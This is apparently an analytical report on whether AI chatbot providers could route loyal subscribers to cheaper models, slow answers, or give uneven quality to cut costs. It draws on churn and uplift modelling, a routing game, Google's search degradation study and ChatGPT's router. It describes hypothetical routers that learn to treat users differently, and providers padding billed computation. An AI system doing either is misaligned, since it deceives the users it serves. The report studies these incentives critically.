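# Varying the quality of AI service by how likely a user is to stay

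## What the practice would be, and what is known of it

Two people each pay $20 a month for the same AI chatbot, and on the same afternoon they send it the same question about a tax form. One of them has been visiting less often and opened the cancellation page last week. The provider predicts that this subscriber is about to leave, so it sends the question to its strongest model and allows plenty of time for the answer. The other subscriber has used the chatbot daily for two years and will probably keep using it whatever happens. The provider sends this subscriber's question to a cheaper model, and the answer is somewhat worse.

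The example is invented. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any general-purpose AI provider varies quality between individuals in this way. But providers already decide for each request which model answers and how long it works, and they could factor in a forecast of whether the user will stay without anyone outside the company noticing.

Service quality is what a user gets for a request: the model, the reasoning time, the speed, the tools and the amount of text the model can take in. An allocation is the provider's rule for deciding who gets which quality. A provider needs three things for an allocation like the one in the example. The first is a prediction about the user, typically of churn, which means leaving or stopping use for a set period. The predicted probability of churn is called the churn risk. The second is a quality setting that the provider can change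 for one user without changing it for others. The third is a goal of either retention, the share of users still there after a given time, or engagement, which is how much people use the service in messages, sessions or days active. A company that predicts churn and emails a discount code has the prediction and the goal, but it is varying the price instead of the service quality.

AI companies have a clear commercial reason to care about retention. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School working paper based on card data from 174 million consumers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers over a year. Consumers increasingly treat the services as close substitutes, and switching spikes around major model releases, which suggests that quality is at least part of why they switch.

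### What a provider can change, and what it can see

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, covers several of the settings. It describes a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model, which spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers, so it costs more and takes longer. Software called a router decides which of the two answers each request. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" models take over. A provider can also change how long a reasoning model works, how quickly a request gets through the queue, and how much of a long conversation or document the model reads.

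Users can notice some of these settings more easily than others. A subscriber who hits a usage limit usually knows it, but someone who gets eight seconds of reasoning where another user got forty has no other answer to compare theirs with.

Most signals of how likely a user is to stay are by-products of ordinary use. People regenerate an answer, rephrase the question, complain, visit less often, or look up how to cancel. Mahmood (2026) points out in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* that the provider does not need to know whether an answer was right, because it can treat follow-up prompts and negative feedback as signs of failure. OpenAI already trains its router on similar behaviour, specifically when users switch models and which responses they prefer, along with measured correctness.

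Leaked code also gives direct evidence that one AI product records frustration. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code, including code from its programming assistant, Claude Code. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the software checks prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to log that the user expressed negativity. It does this by simple text matching, which takes very little computation to run on every message. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, said that the flag does not alter the model's responses and is used to see whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* reports that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, confirmed that the team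 uses the flag to judge whether people are having a good experience and puts it on a dashboard.

The leak shows that the signal exists, but by these accounts nobody was using it to change what a given user got. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that what a company does with such a signal is "a separate governance question". The concern is reasonable, since a company that uses the flag only in a dashboard could later use it to decide how to route a user's requests.

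### Who will leave, and whom better service would keep

Telephone companies tried to predict which customers would leave long before chatbots existed. Mozer, Wolniewicz and colleagues predicted who would leave from the usage, billing, credit and complaint records of nearly 47,000 American wireless subscribers, then used those predictions to work out who should get an incentive to stay. The simplest rule is to rank customers by their risk of leaving and spend the money on those at highest risk.

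The weakness of that rule is that churn risk measures how likely someone is to go, and leaves open whether anything the company does would change it. Uplift modelling estimates the change itself. For users with characteristics x, it is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift(x) = P(stays, given better service and x) − P(stays, given ordinary service and x)

Nobody can observe how the same person would respond to two versions of a service in the same month. The provider therefore runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares what they do, and then measures how the difference varies between kinds of user.

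*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) describes the usual four groups of customers. Persuadables stay only if the company acts. Sure things stay regardless, and lost causes leave regardless. Do-not-disturbs stay unless the company acts. Suppose a provider has 400 subscribers in four sets of 100, each made up mainly of one type, and enough computing capacity to give 100 subscribers a slow reasoning model by default for a month. The numbers below are made up.

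| Group | Would leave with ordinary service | Would leave with the reasoning model | Users kept by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost causes (the project they needed it for has ended) | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Persuadables (they keep getting wrong answers to hard questions) | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Do-not-disturbs (they want quick replies) | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Sure things (they have the habit) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

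If the provider does nothing, 152 people leave. If it ranks by churn risk, it upgrades the lost causes, and 152 people still leave. If it ranks by uplift, it upgrades the persuadables and loses 122. Upgrading all 400 would cost four times as much and lose 132, because the slow model drives away some of the people who wanted speed. (Real groups are messier than this. Even among the "persuadables" in the table, only 30 in 100 actually change their minds, and a provider only ever sees averages over people who look alike.)

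The do-not-disturb group appears in field data. In the experiment behind *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, a service recommended cheaper plans to some of its customers, and 10% of them left within three months, compared with 6% of those it had not contacted. *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* explains that dissatisfied customers often stay mainly out of lethargy, which a call from the company ends. According to *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020), one mobile operator's annual churn rose from 9% to 10% when it sent every customer a retention offer, but fell to 7.8% when it used uplift to pick 30% of customers for the offer.

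The best-known test of the two rules is in *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018), which reports field experiments at two organisations. A North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letter, and a Middle Eastern wireless company texted customers an offer of extra credit. Choosing people by their sensitivity to the offer instead of their churn risk cut churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to AMA's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*. *Segment Discovery*, by Li, Singh and colleagues at Amazon (2024), found a similar difference at a company that sent promotional messages to customers whose predicted likelihood of staying fell below 0.391. In a randomised experiment, the messages tended to make those customers more likely to leave, and customers above 0.6 hardly reacted. An uplift rule that picked just 6.5% of customers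 did better, but the size of the improvement is unclear. Two ways of estimating the gain in retention over the old rule from the experiment's data gave 2.35% and 0.65%.

All of this concerns messages, gifts and offers. The pattern for service quality could be quite different, because better answers do not remind an inactive subscriber of the monthly bill. No AI provider has published such a pattern. The closest public work concerns the average effect of model quality on user engagement. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) presents a method from Google for estimating that effect. The method relies on the fact that a new model may improve a lot at coding and only a little at writing, so users experience different gains from the same release. The paper tests it only on synthetic data, where it recovered 81% to 88% of the effect Tribbia had built into the data.

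A provider that went beyond choosing whom to serve better, and chose whom to serve worse, would need a different measurement. The sure things in the table stay with or without the upgrade, but some may stay because the ordinary service is good, and they might leave if it deteriorated. The provider would want to know their stickiness, meaning how likely they are to keep using the service even if it gets worse. To measure that directly, it would have to make the service worse for some of them and see who stayed. Users may also be sticky without being content. *Selling Subscriptions* (2025) estimates that inertia, modelled as inattention or switching costs, roughly doubles subscription sellers' revenues on average.

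### Two forms the practice could take

In the tax-form example, the provider has a fixed amount of computing power, so it takes reasoning time from loyal users, who will stay anyway, and gives it to frustrated ones, whom a better answer might keep. Helping the frustrated users is hard to object to, since someone who has had three bad answers in a row would presumably like a stronger model on the fourth attempt. The problem is that the capacity comes from loyal subscribers, who pay the same price and do not know about the transfer. How far a provider would go depends partly on the churn penalty, which is the revenue it expects to lose when a user gives up on a task.

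In the other form, the provider gives uneven quality to users who respond to occasional success, whether or not they are about to leave. Most of their answers are mediocre, and a few are excellent. Psychologists call a reward that follows only some attempts, at unpredictable times, an intermittent reward. The provider has to predict whether a particular user will react to uneven quality by trying again or giving up. When users try again, the provider saves money by using the cheap model, and the failed attempts count as engagement.

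This is the more speculative form, partly because the quality of language models' answers varies even when nobody intends it to. A user who gets a brilliant answer after four poor ones learns little about the provider's intentions. Some people already suspect deliberate design. Forum comments collected in The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) compare unpredictable resets of usage limits to a "Skinner's box", the cage in which laboratory animals press a lever for food, but these comments are only suspicions.

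### Ordinary reasons for unequal quality

Most differences in the quality of service users receive have other explanations. Paid tiers are the most familiar one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* states that Plus subscribers get more usage and Pro subscribers get a version with extended reasoning, so buyers can see the difference and decide whether it is worth the money. Routing by task difficulty sends a hard proof to the reasoning model and a request for a synonym to the fast one, whoever is asking. When demand exceeds capacity, a provider may slow everyone down or tighten limits. A safety rule may restrict tools or send a dangerous request to a more cautious model because of what the request contains.

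A user's plan, the request, the load on the servers and the safety rules can all make an answer slower, shorter or worse, and the user may not be able to tell these causes from the practice described here. A provider is engaging in the practice if the quality of service would change when those factors stayed the same and only the forecast of whether the user will stay or keep coming back was different.

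Rationing and routing can both turn into this practice. A provider that is short of capacity has to slow some users down, and if it starts with those least likely to cancel, it is varying quality by how likely they are to stay. OpenAI says its router chooses by conversation type, complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes, none of which is a prediction about the user. But if a company trained a router to maximise return visits and gave it each user's history, the router might learn to treat loyal and wavering users differently, even if no engineer wrote that rule.

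### How much of this exists

The settings are in daily use, and at least one product logs users' frustration. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* indicates that keeping users active is also a goal, describing daily active users as a key measure of success at OpenAI. Mahmood's mathematical model, which is theoretical and not based on a deployed system, shows how a provider might route requests when users can leave. Mahmood also mentions that the provider could estimate a task's value to the user and personalise the routing.

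The closest thing to a documented response to a churn signal is a discount. BGR's *Some ChatGPT Users Are Saving 50% Off Their Plus Subscription* reports that some ChatGPT Plus subscribers get an offer of 50% off when they start to cancel. OpenAI has not explained who qualifies. The article's author got no offer when cancelling in early 2025 after more than a year as a subscriber, and none on a later attempt after a single month. The discount changes what some subscribers pay, but everyone who stays gets the same product.

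Nobody has shown that a prediction about a person affects the quality of the answers that person gets. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that the practice does not occur. Many people examine these products closely, and the Claude Code leak was a chance to find such a link in one of them. But allocation happens on the provider's servers, where outsiders cannot inspect it, and heavy load, a faulty update or bad luck could also explain users' complaints that a model has silently got worse.

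## A model of when a provider gains by serving loyal users worse

A model can show when giving loyal users worse answers would save a provider money, even without a documented case. The closest published one is a routing model that Mahmood presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In it, one provider wants to spend as little as possible, and one user wants a task done without waiting too long.

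### How the model works

The provider has a cheap, fast model that often fails, and a reasoning model that costs more and takes longer but fails less often. Each attempt at the task succeeds with probability p, costs the provider c in computing and takes up user time worth t. A finished task is worth V to the user. If the user gives up, the provider loses P, the churn penalty, because some people who give up on a task later cancel. c, t, V and P are all in the same unit of money.

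The numbers in this example are made up, and V is 1.

| | Cheap model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (p1, p2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Provider's cost per attempt (c1, c2) | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| User's cost of waiting per attempt (t1, t2) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Net value of an attempt to the user (V × p − t) | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Provider's cost per success (c/p) | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The net value of an attempt is what the user can expect to gain from one try, after subtracting the wait. The cost per success is what the provider spends on average if the user keeps trying until the task is done. The cheap model costs more per success here because it needs five attempts on average.

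The provider moves first by choosing which model gets the task. If it picks the cheap model, it also sets the probability s that a failure will send the task to the reasoning model. The user sees this rule and decides whether to keep trying after a failure. The chosen model then attempts the task. Success ends the game, and after a failure the user either gives up or tries again. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds.

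The two sides are solving different problems:

user's payoff = V × (chance that the task eventually succeeds) − (total expected waiting cost)

provider's cost = (total expected computing cost) + P × (chance that the user gives up)

The user's payoff includes no price, because a subscriber pays the same fee however many questions they ask. The only downside of an extra attempt is the wait. If the provider offers only one model, the user's best choice is to keep trying if the net value of an attempt is positive and to give up after the first failure if it is negative. In the example, another attempt is worthwhile with the reasoning model but not with the cheap model.

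### Two subscribers with the same question

Suppose the provider uses the cheap model and never escalates. The user waits once, gets a good answer with probability 0.2, and otherwise gives up, for an expected payoff of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Trying until it worked would be worse, at −0.5. The provider pays 0.15 for the attempt and has an 0.8 chance of losing P, so its expected cost is 0.15 + 0.8P.

With the reasoning model, the user keeps trying until the task is done, which takes 1.25 attempts on average. The user's payoff is 1 − 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the provider's cost is 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. The two options cost the provider the same when P is 0.4375, and when P is lower, the provider saves money by letting the user fail.

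| | Loyal user (P = 0.2) | User a failure might drive away (P = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's cost with the cheap model | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Provider's cost with the reasoning model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What the user gets | Cheap model | Reasoning model |
| User's payoff | −0.1 | 0.375 |

The provider saves 0.19 by giving the loyal user the cheap model, and the loyal user loses 0.475. Mahmood analyses a single user with a fixed P. This comparison extends that analysis by letting P differ between users and applying the same result to each user separately.

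The result behind the table is Theorem 4, which covers tasks where only the reasoning model is worth waiting for (V × p1 < t1 and V × p2 > t2). If the cheap model costs more per success, as it does here, the theorem gives a threshold:

P1 = (c2/p2 − c1) / (1 − p1)

When P is below P1, the provider does best to use the cheap model and never escalate, but above P1 it should go straight to the reasoning model. In the example, P1 is (0.5 − 0.15) / 0.8 = 0.4375.

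The other half of the theorem is less comforting for the user who might leave. If the cheap model costs less per success, the threshold becomes

P2 = (c1(1 − s0) + c2 × s0/p2) / (p1 + (1 − p1)s0)

where s0 is the smallest chance of escalation that stops the user from giving up. Below P2 the provider again uses the cheap model and lets the user go. Above P2 it starts with the cheap model and escalates after a failure with probability s0. Writing n1 and n2 for the two net values, s0 = −n1 / (n2/p2 − n1), which is about 0.21 in the example.

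Suppose the cheap model's cost falls from 0.15 to 0.05 and nothing else changes. P2 is then about 0.39. The provider no longer sends the user with P = 1 straight to the reasoning model. It spends just enough to keep them from giving up, by starting them on the cheap model with a 21% chance of escalation after each failure. They finish the task, but waiting lowers their payoff by 1.1 on average, to −0.1, the same as the loyal user's.

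Mahmood measures the harm with a "misalignment gap":

gap = (user's payoff under the best possible routing rule) − (user's payoff under the provider's cheapest rule)

In the original example, the gap is 0.475 for the loyal user and zero for the other user, but with the cheaper model it is 0.475 for both.

### Who counts as loyal

P depends on how much revenue the provider still expects from a user and on how much a failed task raises the chance that the user cancels. If a subscriber would bring in another 4 units and a failed task raises the chance of cancelling by 5 percentage points, P is 0.2. If it raises the chance by 25 points, P is 1.

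P differs from churn risk. Lost causes, who will cancel whatever happens, have a very high churn risk but a P near zero. A provider that followed this analysis would give the cheap model to them and to its most loyal users, and keep the reasoning model for people whose decision to stay depends on the answer.

The provider would also have to be very sure of its estimates. Suppose one unit is worth 10 cents, so that an attempt by the reasoning model costs 4 cents and the threshold of 0.4375 is about 4.4 cents. If the subscriber would otherwise pay another $200, good service pays for itself when a failed task raises the chance of cancelling by more than about 1 in 4,600. It is hard to see how a provider could measure such a small effect for any one kind of user. For a long programming job that costs $4 per attempt, with the other per-task amounts scaled up to match, the increase needed is about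 1 in 46. The temptation to serve loyal users worse is therefore much stronger for long, expensive jobs than for quick questions.

Loyalty makes no difference for some tasks. The model has four cases, depending on which AI models are worth the wait to the user.

| Worth waiting for | What the user does after a failure | What is cheapest for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | Always tries again | The model with the lower cost per success, whatever P is |
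| Neither model | Always gives up | The cheap model if P is at most (c2 − c1)/(p2 − p1), otherwise the reasoning model |
| Only the reasoning model | Gives up on the cheap model unless escalation is likely enough | Depends on P, as in Theorem 4 |
| Only the cheap model | Tries again unless escalation to the slow model is too likely | If P is low enough, escalating so that the user gives up; if P is high and the cheap model costs less per success, staying with the cheap model |

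If both models are good enough, users never leave, so the provider has no reason to care who is loyal. Users can still lose out, because the provider wants the model with the lowest computing cost per success, while the user wants the one with the least waiting per success. In the last row, the provider can get a user who wants a quick, simple answer to give up by moving them to the reasoning model, an apparent upgrade.

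### Slowing the service down

The model's most pessimistic result is about speed. Suppose competition fixes the subscription price, and both models are worth waiting for. Users would normally keep trying until their tasks were done, at the provider's expense. But the provider can hold answers back until the wait is no longer worth it, so that users give up after one failure. According to Proposition 2, this never raises the provider's costs if

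P ≤ the smaller of c1/p1 and c2/p2

The right-hand side is the provider's lowest average cost of finishing the task. If losing the user's task costs less than that, the provider would rather the user gave up. Mahmood describes the delay as a "hidden price increase".

The original example does not qualify, because its cheap model was never worth the wait. Suppose instead that the success rates and computing costs are the same, but the waiting cost is 0.1 for the cheap model and 0.3 for the reasoning model. The provider uses the reasoning model and spends 0.5, and the user's payoff is 0.625. Now suppose the provider deliberately slows the cheap model, which it was not using, until its waiting cost is 0.25, and leaves the reasoning model alone. It sends the loyal user with P = 0.2 to the slowed model, and that user gives up after one failure. The provider's cost falls to 0.31 and the user's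 payoff falls to −0.05.

A provider can also gain by answering badly for reasons unrelated to computing costs. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, model an AI that competes with a human question-and-answer forum. If the AI declines some questions on a new topic, or answers them badly, more people ask on the forum, and their discussions become training data that later improves the AI. In one ten-round example, staying silent for the first four rounds raises the AI company's revenue by about 5% and users' total welfare by about 7.6%. In other cases the company gains and users lose. The rule for withholding good answers depends on how new the topic is and applies to all users, which makes it much easier to defend than a rule that singles out loyal users.

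### Making it expensive to let users fail

P has to be higher than the cost of finishing the task to prevent deliberate slowing. Mahmood suggests that users could cancel more readily or opt out of routing and choose the model themselves, or that providers could offer guarantees.

Cancelling more readily would work for users who are willing to do it, but the loyal users in the example have a low P because they are reluctant to cancel. A guarantee seems more promising for them. If the provider had to credit a user 0.24 for every abandoned task, the loyal user's P would rise from 0.2 to 0.44, just enough to make the reasoning model cheaper. But users could then claim credits for tasks that went fine.

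Letting users choose the model closes the gap completely in the example, since the user picks the reasoning model and gets 0.375. But that model costs the provider more, and under a flat fee only the wait discourages users from picking the most expensive model for everything. A provider would probably respond with usage limits. It could also shorten a model's reasoning time without changing the model's name, so the choice protects users only if the name reliably describes what they get.

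### What the model leaves out

The user in the model knows the routing rule and how often each model succeeds. Real users know neither, and Mahmood suggests that they would act on what they infer from past answers. Hiding the rule does not always help the provider, and it helps most when the cheap model costs very little to run. If the loyal user in the original example wrongly believes that the reasoning model is answering, they keep trying, and the provider spends 0.75 on average instead of the 0.5 for honest service. But if each attempt by the cheap model costs only 0.05, the provider spends 0.25, while the user loses 1.5 to waiting on a task worth 1.

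The model also treats attempts as independent, so a language model that has failed four times is as likely to succeed on the fifth try as on the first. That is doubtful for hard problems, where a language model will often repeat its mistake. Retrying is then a greater burden on both sides than the model predicts. It can be a smaller one if the user's follow-up messages add useful information. Mahmood used a language model to help with the paper's proofs, and found that proof sketches often became useful after 2 to 10 further prompts. Mahmood's patience with certain tasks also declined over time, whereas the model's user never gets tired.

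In practice, an attempt counts as successful if the user accepts it. Someone who copies a wrong figure into a tax form and closes the chat looks like a satisfied customer. A cheap model that makes plausible mistakes would therefore seem better than it is, and a provider that routes requests based on users' reactions would use it too often.

The user also cannot refuse the first attempt. This matters for the loyal subscriber, who knows the cheap model is worth −0.1 and would be better off doing the task some other way. If they could decline, and the provider still lost P, their payoff would be 0 instead of −0.1. The provider would save even more, since it would lose 0.2 and spend nothing on computing.

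Treating P as fixed is probably a worse simplification. In Mahmood's motivating example, a mathematician gives up on several theorems and eventually cancels. Each bad experience presumably makes a loyal user a little less loyal, so a provider that looked only at the current P would keep serving people badly until they were close to leaving, when a good answer might come too late to keep them.

Finally, the model has only one provider. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) lets several providers choose how much computing to use on each answer and compete for users on quality minus price. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025) adds rivals with limited capacity and congestion. When rivals are good, a failed task is more likely to send a user elsewhere, so P should be higher. That seems to be the situation at the end of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s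 revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, describes OpenAI's annualised revenue as barely moving from about $50 billion in two months, while Google's latest model takes market share. But competition also makes it harder to raise prices, and slowing the service is attractive because the price is fixed. OpenAI reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, so it has good reason to save on computing.

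### Subscriptions, advertising and metered use

Everything so far assumes a flat fee. The subscriber pays $20 whether they ask ten questions or a thousand, so every extra attempt costs the provider money, and the cheapest subscriber to serve is one who rarely asks anything. With advertising, each attempt can also bring in money.

Suppose the user in the original example is on a free plan, and each attempt shows an ad worth 0.2 to the provider. The ad revenue is another addition to Mahmood's model. An attempt by the cheap model now earns the provider 0.05 after computing costs, while an attempt by the reasoning model still loses 0.2. For any user with P above about 0.04, the provider does best by starting with the cheap model and escalating 21% of the time after a failure. The user makes 3.3 attempts on average instead of 1.25 and ends up with −0.1. The provider earns about 0.02, whereas good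 service would have cost it 0.25. The result closely resembles an intermittent reward, with mostly poor answers and an occasional good one, and it follows from the costs alone, without assuming that people find uneven quality compelling.

ChatGPT now has a substantial advertising business. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the first test to 9 February 2026, for logged-in American adults on the Free and $8-a-month Go plans. More expensive plans have no ads. By October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, the ads had reached 83 countries and the platform had more than 100,000 advertisers. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said annualised ad revenue had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized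 Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the increase may not last. Even at the higher rate, ads bring in about 6% of the company's revenue.

Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day. The model would predict this, since without ad income a free user's messages only cost the provider money.

Whether OpenAI gains from making people ask twice is much less clear. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists both payment per view, which rewards extra messages, and payment per click. But OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) states that most campaigns now bid for clicks or other outcomes. A frustrated user rephrasing the same question for the third time may not click on anything, so the example's 0.2 per attempt is a high estimate.

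OpenAI has also made promises that would rule the strategy out. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) commits the company to answers "optimized based on what's most helpful to you" and states that it does not optimise for time spent. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads hit 100M in six weeks* doubts that OpenAI will keep the promise when it has quarterly revenue targets to meet, because advertising-funded platforms eventually come under pressure to keep people on the product longer. There is no evidence that OpenAI has broken it. However, the promise is about advertising and time spent, and a provider can keep users' time on the product short and still save money on a subscriber by using a cheaper model.

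When a provider bills by use, loyal customers may pay for more computing than they need, whereas under a flat fee they get too little. Businesses that build on a provider's models usually pay for the computing they use, so a heavy user brings in income. A user who pays per attempt also gives up sooner, which limits how much the provider can profit from failures. The provider can gain more by charging for work the user did not need. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses a technique in which a model works through a question along several separate paths and compares the results. A dishonest provider can run extra paths and reorder them so that each one looks necessary, and even the most powerful audit cannot reliably detect this.

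### Users who learn the rule

If users discover that wavering customers get better answers, they have a reason to pretend to waver. In the original example, a loyal user who convinces the provider that P is 1 moves from −0.1 to 0.375. Bluffing is easy, since anyone can open the cancellation page or type an angry phrase.

Once enough people bluff, the signal stops being useful and the provider has to treat everyone alike. Suppose all users have a P of either 0.2 or 1. If more than about 70% of them are loyal, the average P is below 0.4375, and the provider gives everyone the cheap model, including the people who really are about to leave. If fewer are loyal, everyone gets the reasoning model. So bluffing can help honest loyal users or hurt honest wavering ones, depending on the mix. The provider would probably look for signals that are harder to fake, such as a real fall in visits. Users would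 then have to visit less than they wanted to in order to get good answers.

A provider could instead reserve its best model for conversations where a mistake would do serious harm, such as someone asking whether to go to the emergency room. This is a much better reason for unequal service than loyalty, but people could exploit it too. Someone who wanted help with a job application might claim to be suicidal about the outcome, and prompting guides might recommend the trick. Invented emergencies could also make the answers worse, because the model would be responding to a false situation. Limiting how often each user can trigger the better model would contain the cost, but it might deny that model to someone with two real emergencies.

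Claiming that a task matters more does not always help a user whose provider only minimises costs. Suppose the loyal user says that the answer is worth 2 instead of 1. The provider now expects them to keep trying with either model, so it picks the one with the lower cost per success. With the original costs, that is the reasoning model, so the exaggeration works. But if the cheap model costs only 0.05 per attempt, the provider uses it every time, because it can count on the user to keep asking. A user who does value the answer at 2 then tries five times on average and ends up with 0.5, compared with 1.375 if the provider had used the reasoning model.

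## Google Search and ChatGPT: quality measured against use

The routing model depends on the churn penalty, which outsiders can only guess at. A company can measure something close to it by making its service better or worse for some people and watching how much they use it afterwards. Google did this with its search engine, and some of the results became public in an antitrust case. OpenAI also faced the question of how quality affects use in 2025, when it started sending more ChatGPT questions to a slower, more careful model. Both companies looked at averages over huge groups of users, and there is no sign that either used the results to decide what quality of service a particular person would get.

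### What Google learned from worse results

In *United States v. Google LLC* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. Much of the case concerned contracts under which Google paid billions of dollars to be the default search engine on Android phones and Apple devices.

Mehta also had to decide whether Google had monopoly power. To decide that, courts often ask whether a company can raise its prices without losing its customers. Users don't pay to search on Google, so the nearest equivalent for them is a drop in quality. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, Mehta wrote that Google "conducted a quality degradation study" in 2020, which showed that it "would not lose search revenue" if it made search significantly worse.

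Google measures the quality of its search results by paying people to rate them and turning the ratings into a score called IS, for "information satisfaction". Because a point on that scale is hard to picture, Google's staff also expressed changes in Wikipedias. One Wikipedia is how much worse the results would be if Wikipedia disappeared from them. *Google Quality Issues*, a comment from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, describes a drop of about two Wikipedias and puts the loss at less than 1% of global search revenue.

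Mehta considered the ability to make a product worse "without concern of losing consumers" to be "proof of monopoly power", just as the ability to raise prices would be. If people could easily have switched to an equally good search engine, a drop in quality that large should have led many of them to do so.

The finding doesn't explain why people stayed. Some may have found the worse results good enough. Others may never have thought of changing the default, or may have tried a rival and liked it less. The court did not need to separate these groups, but a provider would need to if it wanted to give its loyal users worse service.

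An average also doesn't show which users reacted. A 1% fall in use could mean that everyone searched 1% less, or that 98% of people searched as much as before and 2% halved their searches. In the second case, a company that could identify the 2% could give them the better results and save money on everyone else. Nothing disclosed in the case suggests that Google tried this.

### An engineer's objection

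Ryan Moulton thinks the court misread the evidence. He has worked on Google's search rankings for more than 18 years and set up experiments that the case drew on. In May 2025 he posted a series of objections on X, which Search Engine Roundtable collected. His main objection was that quality does affect use. He wrote, "When search results are worse, people attempt fewer tasks," and said that people attempt more when results improve.

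Moulton also thinks the judge mistook big numbers for small ones and treated a 1% change as basically zero. Google's search advertising brought in about $104 billion in 2020, so 1% was roughly $1 billion a year, an amount few companies would dismiss. It is still a small loss for a large drop in quality, if "two Wikipedias" fairly describes the drop.

Moulton doubts that this is a fair way to judge the effect. As far as Moulton knows, nobody ran an experiment that removed Wikipedia, and the unit was only meant to give a rough sense of what the human ratings measure. The ranking team had used the unit to show how much they had improved search, and had separately shown that better rankings brought significant growth in users. Moulton says the government's lawyers then got a small number by dividing one of these large numbers by the other.

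There is a statistical problem with that ratio too. Moulton points out that both measures are very noisy, so the correlation between them understates the real effect. Suppose Google estimates the effect of quality by comparing many changes to its rankings, each with an imperfect quality score. If the errors in the scores are random, then

estimated effect = true effect × (real variation in quality) / (real variation + variation due to error)

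If half the variation in the quality scores is error, a true effect of 2% looks like 1%. This matters less when a company makes results worse by a large, known amount for randomly chosen users, because noise then makes the estimate less certain without pushing it towards zero.

Moulton recommended a paper on measuring these effects and highlighted one of its lessons, that short-term and long-term measures of use can move in opposite directions. Suppose someone does ten tasks a week on Google and needs two searches for each, or 20 in total. If the results get worse and each task takes three searches, the total rises to 30. If ad revenue depends on the number of searches, Google earns more from this person until they give up a third of their tasks, which could take months. A short experiment could therefore show that worse results leave revenue unchanged or even increase it. Moulton says that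 Google tries to count the extra searches and time as a burden on the user.

Moulton is less persuasive on what drives Google's decisions. The posts describe a strict firewall between search and advertising, which kept even the person who set up the experiments from learning their effect on ad revenue. However, the plaintiffs' proposed findings, republished online as *Google’s Contracts Reduce Investment And Innovation Among Market Participants*, quote internal documents in which Google's finance staff put a value on quality. In 2019 they estimated how much yearly revenue a 0.1-point gain in IS would add, though the amount is redacted in the public version. According to another document, Google has to weigh costs against benefits at every launch because it cannot afford to launch everything. Engineers may well have worked without seeing revenue figures while others at the company used them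 to decide how much to spend on quality.

The same documents show that Google has at least some incentive to improve its results, because its finance staff attach revenue to each tenth of a point. This counts against the harshest reading of the study, Open Markets Institute's conclusion that Google has "no real incentives" to improve them. Moulton is right to find it perverse that experiments meant to improve search are used as evidence that Google doesn't care about it.

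Mehta's conclusion is narrower and holds up better. When results get worse, people can search less without switching to another search engine, and only switching would show that competition holds Google back. If Google loses 1% of its revenue because people look up fewer things, it has a reason to improve, but it may still have little to fear from Bing. *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the later opinion on remedies from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine. If that makes rivals easier to reach, the same drop in quality should cost Google more than it did in 2020.

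### Facebook's crashing app

In January 2016 The Information reported that Facebook had run a much cruder experiment several years earlier, deliberately crashing its Android app for some users, for hours at a time, to find the point at which they would give up on it. Facebook wanted to know what would happen if Google ever removed its apps from the Android store. According to the report, it never found the point at which users would give up, because people kept coming back, some of them through the website. The account rests on one unnamed source, so it deserves some caution. The experiment also involved a complete failure that anyone would notice, and people who could still reach the same friends through a browser had not really lost the service.

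### The GPT-5 router

GPT-5's router, described earlier, began as OpenAI's attempt to give people better answers. Before August 2025, ChatGPT users chose from a long menu of models, and most of them rarely chose a reasoning model. The router chose for them, although they could still ask for the reasoning model by typing, in OpenAI's example, "think hard about this".

The effect on use of the reasoning models was large. The Decoder reports that shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published figures for the share of users who used a reasoning model each day.

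| | Before the router | Shortly after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

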